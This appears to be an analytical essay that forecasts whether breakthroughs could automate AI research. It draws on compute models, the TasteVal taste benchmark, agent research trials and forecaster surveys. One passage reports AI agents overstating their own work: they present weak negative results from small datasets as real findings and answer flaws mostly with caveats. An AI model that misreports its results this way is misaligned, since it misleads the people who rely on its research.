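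Strangely, the people who most doubt existing methods give the highest chance of early automation in the last column, because the calculation assumes that any breakthrough would be enough. But if AI lacks continual learning, as some of them may think, a better way to filter web pages would not supply it. If only one breakthrough in five supplies what is missing, one every two years becomes one useful breakthrough every ten, and the 88% falls to 40%. In the same row, the forecast based on one breakthrough every ten years falls from 40% to 14%.

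The right base rate also depends on how different the new method has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries that led to modern language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024, and discusses how far back a new kind of AI would have to branch off. A method that only supplies a missing component might branch off very late. It also would not have to speed up progress beyond the measured trend, because a new method can be essential just to keep the trend going. The closest historical rate for this kind of advance in AI is one field-changing method every three to four years, although only some of those would supply the right component.

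Byrnes expects a much earlier branch. Since 2010, only the switch to deep learning looks comparable, and that single case would suggest a rate of about one every 17 years. At that rate, there is a 25% chance of such a breakthrough within five years and a 77% chance within 25. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

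## Why might a breakthrough not be enough to automate AI research?

A breakthrough would not automate AI research by itself. It would have to improve abilities that research needs. Developers would have to refine it, supply it with data, train large models with it, and then fix whatever those models still did badly. The models would need research taste as well as coding ability, and enough computing power to test their ideas. Any of these steps could fail or take years.

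### From discovery to coding agents

Many breakthroughs would do little for AI research. A better way to control robots could transform factories, for example, but AI researchers work mostly with text and code. Even reasoning models helped most with problems whose answers a computer can check, which leaves out much of research.

A breakthrough of the right kind would still need development. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks it would probably involve a new type of training, and that developers would need time to collect new kinds of data for it and scale it up. The largest training runs alone can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

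It took a long time to get from the transformer to useful coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code on their own. The later dates below come from Greenblatt and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, a very large transformer |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023–2025 | Anthropic's staff ask chatbots for short pieces of code and copy them into their own files |
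| Mid-2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes, in Greenblatt's view, the first model that can do a little software engineering on its own |
| 2025–2026 | Coding agents at Anthropic write and edit code themselves, sometimes whole files |

The first slightly capable agent appeared about seven years after the transformer. The transformer was not enough on its own, because developers also needed far more computing power and several later methods, including training on human feedback.

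Reasoning models became useful much sooner. Coding agents spread through Anthropic within about a year of OpenAI's first reasoning model, partly because developers could apply the new training to their existing language models. A breakthrough that adds one missing component to existing models might also take about a year to become useful. One that replaces language models could take much longer, although Byrnes, who expects such a replacement, thinks it would go from impressive results to superintelligence within two years.

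### How the conditions reduce the probability

Suppose trend-breaking breakthroughs come once every ten years, each has a 30% chance of being the kind that can automate AI research, and automation takes one year from the discovery. We want the chance that a breakthrough will automate AI research within three years. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the last two.

To meet the deadline, the breakthrough has to arrive in the first two years. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of at least one breakthrough in that time is

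1 − e^(−0.1 × 2) = 18%

Multiplying by the 30% chance that the breakthrough is the right kind gives about 5%. If the first breakthrough is the wrong kind, a second could still arrive in time, but this adds less than half a percentage point. A forecast based only on the breakthrough rate would have been 26%.

The delay matters a lot when the deadline is near. If automation takes two years from the discovery instead of one, the chance falls to about 3%, and if it takes three years, the chance is zero. With a ten-year deadline, several breakthroughs could arrive, so it is better to count only the useful ones, which come at a rate of 0.03 a year. A one-year delay then lowers the chance of automation through a breakthrough only from 26% to 24%.

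The chance of meeting the three-year deadline still depends heavily on the breakthrough rate. At one breakthrough every two years, useful ones come at a rate of 0.15 a year, and the chance rises from about 5% to 26%. All these figures exclude the possibility that existing methods automate research without a breakthrough.

A few moderate doubts are enough to produce a figure like 30%. A forecaster might give a breakthrough a 60% chance of improving the abilities that research needs, a 70% chance of leaving no other important skill missing, and a 70% chance of avoiding a shortage of computing power. Multiplying these gives 29%. That figure is too low if the doubts are not independent, because a breakthrough powerful enough to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the others.

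### The last weak skills

AI could do most research tasks very well and still need people for the rest. Greenblatt expects "last mile problems" of this kind. Full automation probably requires many skills that most tasks of moderate length do not, and some of these skills may be especially hard to train with existing methods.

AI's time horizon is already much longer on easily checked software than on ordinary company work. In his 2026 update for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he thinks the time horizon on easily checked software could be well over 100 times as long as on METR's tasks. A breakthrough that mainly improved AI at this kind of software would look impressive but might do little for the work that people still have to do.

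METR's comparison also uses a lower standard than full automation requires. METR times good software engineers, but an AI that replaces a company's engineers has to match the best of them on the hardest tasks. Greenblatt observes that AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals at a task to beating everyone.

The time horizon trend may already account for some of AI's weak skills, because longer tasks tend to involve more varied skills. Developers would then have to fix many of these weaknesses just to keep the trend going. But Greenblatt points out that full automation might then come only at surprisingly long horizons, when AI can reliably complete varied tasks that take a person many years. He also expects partial automation to help developers fix the remaining weaknesses faster.

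### How much would faster engineering help?

Greenblatt estimates that if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress would be only about 70% faster. The gain is this small because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and they also need computing power for experiments. Some progress also comes from larger training runs, which a company cannot get just by writing code faster. Two simple models fit his estimate but give different answers for larger speed-ups.

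In the first, a fixed share of the work speeds up and the rest takes as long as before. If the share is f and that part becomes x times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/x)

For a tenfold speed-up in engineering to make progress 1.7 times as fast, engineering has to take up about 46% of research time (f). Because the other 54% would take as long as before, progress could be at most about 1.8 times as fast, even if engineering took no time at all.

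The second model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to describe how inputs combine. If engineering becomes x times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of

x^0.23

The exponent is 0.23 because 10^0.23 is about 1.7. This model has no ceiling, because researchers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. If engineering became very cheap, for example, they could put much more work into reducing the computing power each experiment uses.

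| Speed-up of engineers | Speed-up of AI progress with a fixed share | Speed-up of AI progress with Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 times | 4.9 times |

Suppose full automation is four years away at today's pace, and a breakthrough immediately makes engineers 100 times faster. The wait would fall to about 2.2 years in the first model and 1.4 years in the second. We cannot yet tell from AI companies' data which model is closer to the truth. With a 12-times speed-up, the highest that Anthropic's staff reported, progress would be between 1.7 and 1.8 times as fast in both models.

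Progress could speed up far more if AI also took over work outside engineering. If the share of work that AI speeds up rose from 46% to 90%, making that work 100 times faster would make progress about nine times as fast, even in the model with a ceiling. To reach 90%, AI would have to choose and interpret experiments as well as write the code.

### Does AI have research taste?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures one part of research taste, the choice of experiments, separately from the work of running them. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and a coding agent ran it and reported the results. The model or expert then chose the next one, with up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The eight tasks covered work such as selecting text for pretraining and fine-tuning existing models.

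Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, gave each task to at least two of them, and compared 20 models with the best human attempt. They scored each model by its compute multiplier, which measures how efficiently it used computing time. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration, so recent models have improved mainly by reaching good results sooner.

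The tasks may not have required much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 of the submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Most combined known methods, and only 8% changed one substantially. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is less inventive than people.

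A more important limitation is that the models could see a score of how well they were doing, and researchers at AI companies rarely have such a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts were not tested without the score. TasteVal also gives every participant a problem to work on, so it does not test whether they can choose problems worth solving.

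Results on open-ended research are much worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, web access and separate credit for running experiments on chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

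The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

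Kirgis and colleagues first used Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. However, they studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches.

The same model, Opus 4.8, did far better on TasteVal, where its multiplier of 0.84 was close to the best human attempts. It could choose efficient experiments when it had a score to improve, but it could not decide what evidence would answer an open question. A breakthrough could make AI much better at improving a score without making it good enough at answering open questions. However, Opus 5.5's TasteVal multiplier is nearly three times as high as Opus 4.8's, so the newest models may also do better on open-ended research.

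Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend in research taste into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings. The chance that better research taste alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The failures Kirgis and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that.

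### Would researchers run out of computing power?

More ideas do not help a company that lacks the computing power to test them, but better-chosen experiments do. If a company can run 100 large experiments a year, and AI chooses them so well that each is worth 2.3 of the old ones, the company makes as much progress as it would have with 230. Better taste can therefore make up for some of the shortage of computing power, although TasteVal measured this only for one experiment at a time on one chip.

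A shortage of computing power can delay automation after a breakthrough, because developers need to run experiments to turn the breakthrough into an automated researcher. It can also keep that researcher from making progress much faster than people did, since it needs experiments too. But the shortage does not rule out full automation, which only requires AI to do research as fast as people would with the same chips.

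The shortage will be more serious if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose researchers can trust a result only if they test it at 1% of the scale of the largest training run. When that run becomes ten times bigger, every test needs ten times as much compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that in that case, according to the limited data available, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

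The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with computing power, so small tests would have underestimated it. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this.

A breakthrough that reduces the computing power needed for research may also fail to increase the number of experiments a company runs. If a new method halves the computing power needed for each experiment, the company can run twice as many. But it may instead use the method to train a more capable model with its existing chips. If its experiments have to scale up with that model, each one will use as much computing power as before. The company would benefit more if it kept its largest model at the same level of capability and used the saved computing power for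 extra experiments.

Data could be another limit, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. This would matter less with a method that learned as efficiently as people do. AI research also has an advantage over fields such as biology, because AI agents can quickly test many changes to a program and learn from the results.

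### Could feedback finish the job?

A breakthrough that automated only part of research might still lead to full automation if it sped up the remaining work enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong this feedback is and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or computing power.

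Their basic model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better efficiency affects research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps researchers find improvements. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the yearly amount of improvement changes directly when efficiency rises by 1%. The same rise also has an indirect effect because it makes AI more capable by an amount c, and b measures how much a given gain in capability adds to the yearly amount of improvement. Because b and c multiply, the feedback is weak if either is small. For example, b could be small if AI still lacked research taste or if researchers ran short of computing power for experiments.

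Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, research productivity would have to rise about sevenfold a year, but their estimate implies a little over threefold. They call the calculation rough and say that feedback seems to be getting stronger. Even below the 15% threshold, feedback can shorten the wait for automation because companies are still adding computing power.

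Better research taste might close the gap, but perhaps only after full automation. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to this model and found that progress could sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only under favorable assumptions, and not at all if experiments also take more than about 30% of spending.

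Anthropic's figures show that AI can take over a lot of work without a matching increase in speed. The company reports a 26-fold rise in the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% now took no time and everything else took as long as before, progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, but its estimate covers a longer period and includes the effects of AI assistance that was less independent.

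People who predict a rapid acceleration expect the feedback from better AI to faster research to become much stronger once AI can do all the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

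If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If r is above 1, feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites more recent estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at that level and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

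These estimates have wide margins of error, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1. They may also be too high. Computing power grew rapidly during the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger budgets.

Once AI can match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the few thousand people it employs now. But this estimate is based only on how many AI researchers the company's chips could run, and doesn't account for how many experiments it could run. Eth and Davidson expect shortages of computing power and long training runs to slow progress, but think AI could get around both by making experiments and training more efficient.

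Even if they are right, their main argument is a good reason to expect rapid progress after full automation, but not to assume that a breakthrough would get AI there. Greenblatt makes a similar distinction. In 2025 he thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once AI fully automated AI research, he would probably expect it to beat all humans at their jobs within a year. He put full automation at around 2030 or 2031.

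Forecasters disagree about how much capable AI researchers would speed up progress. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. This meant a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting both computing power and better algorithms. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

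The survey then asked both groups to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought that even AI this capable would probably not triple the pace by the deadline. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only when they supposed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. With only 18 participants, the medians could easily change in a larger survey.
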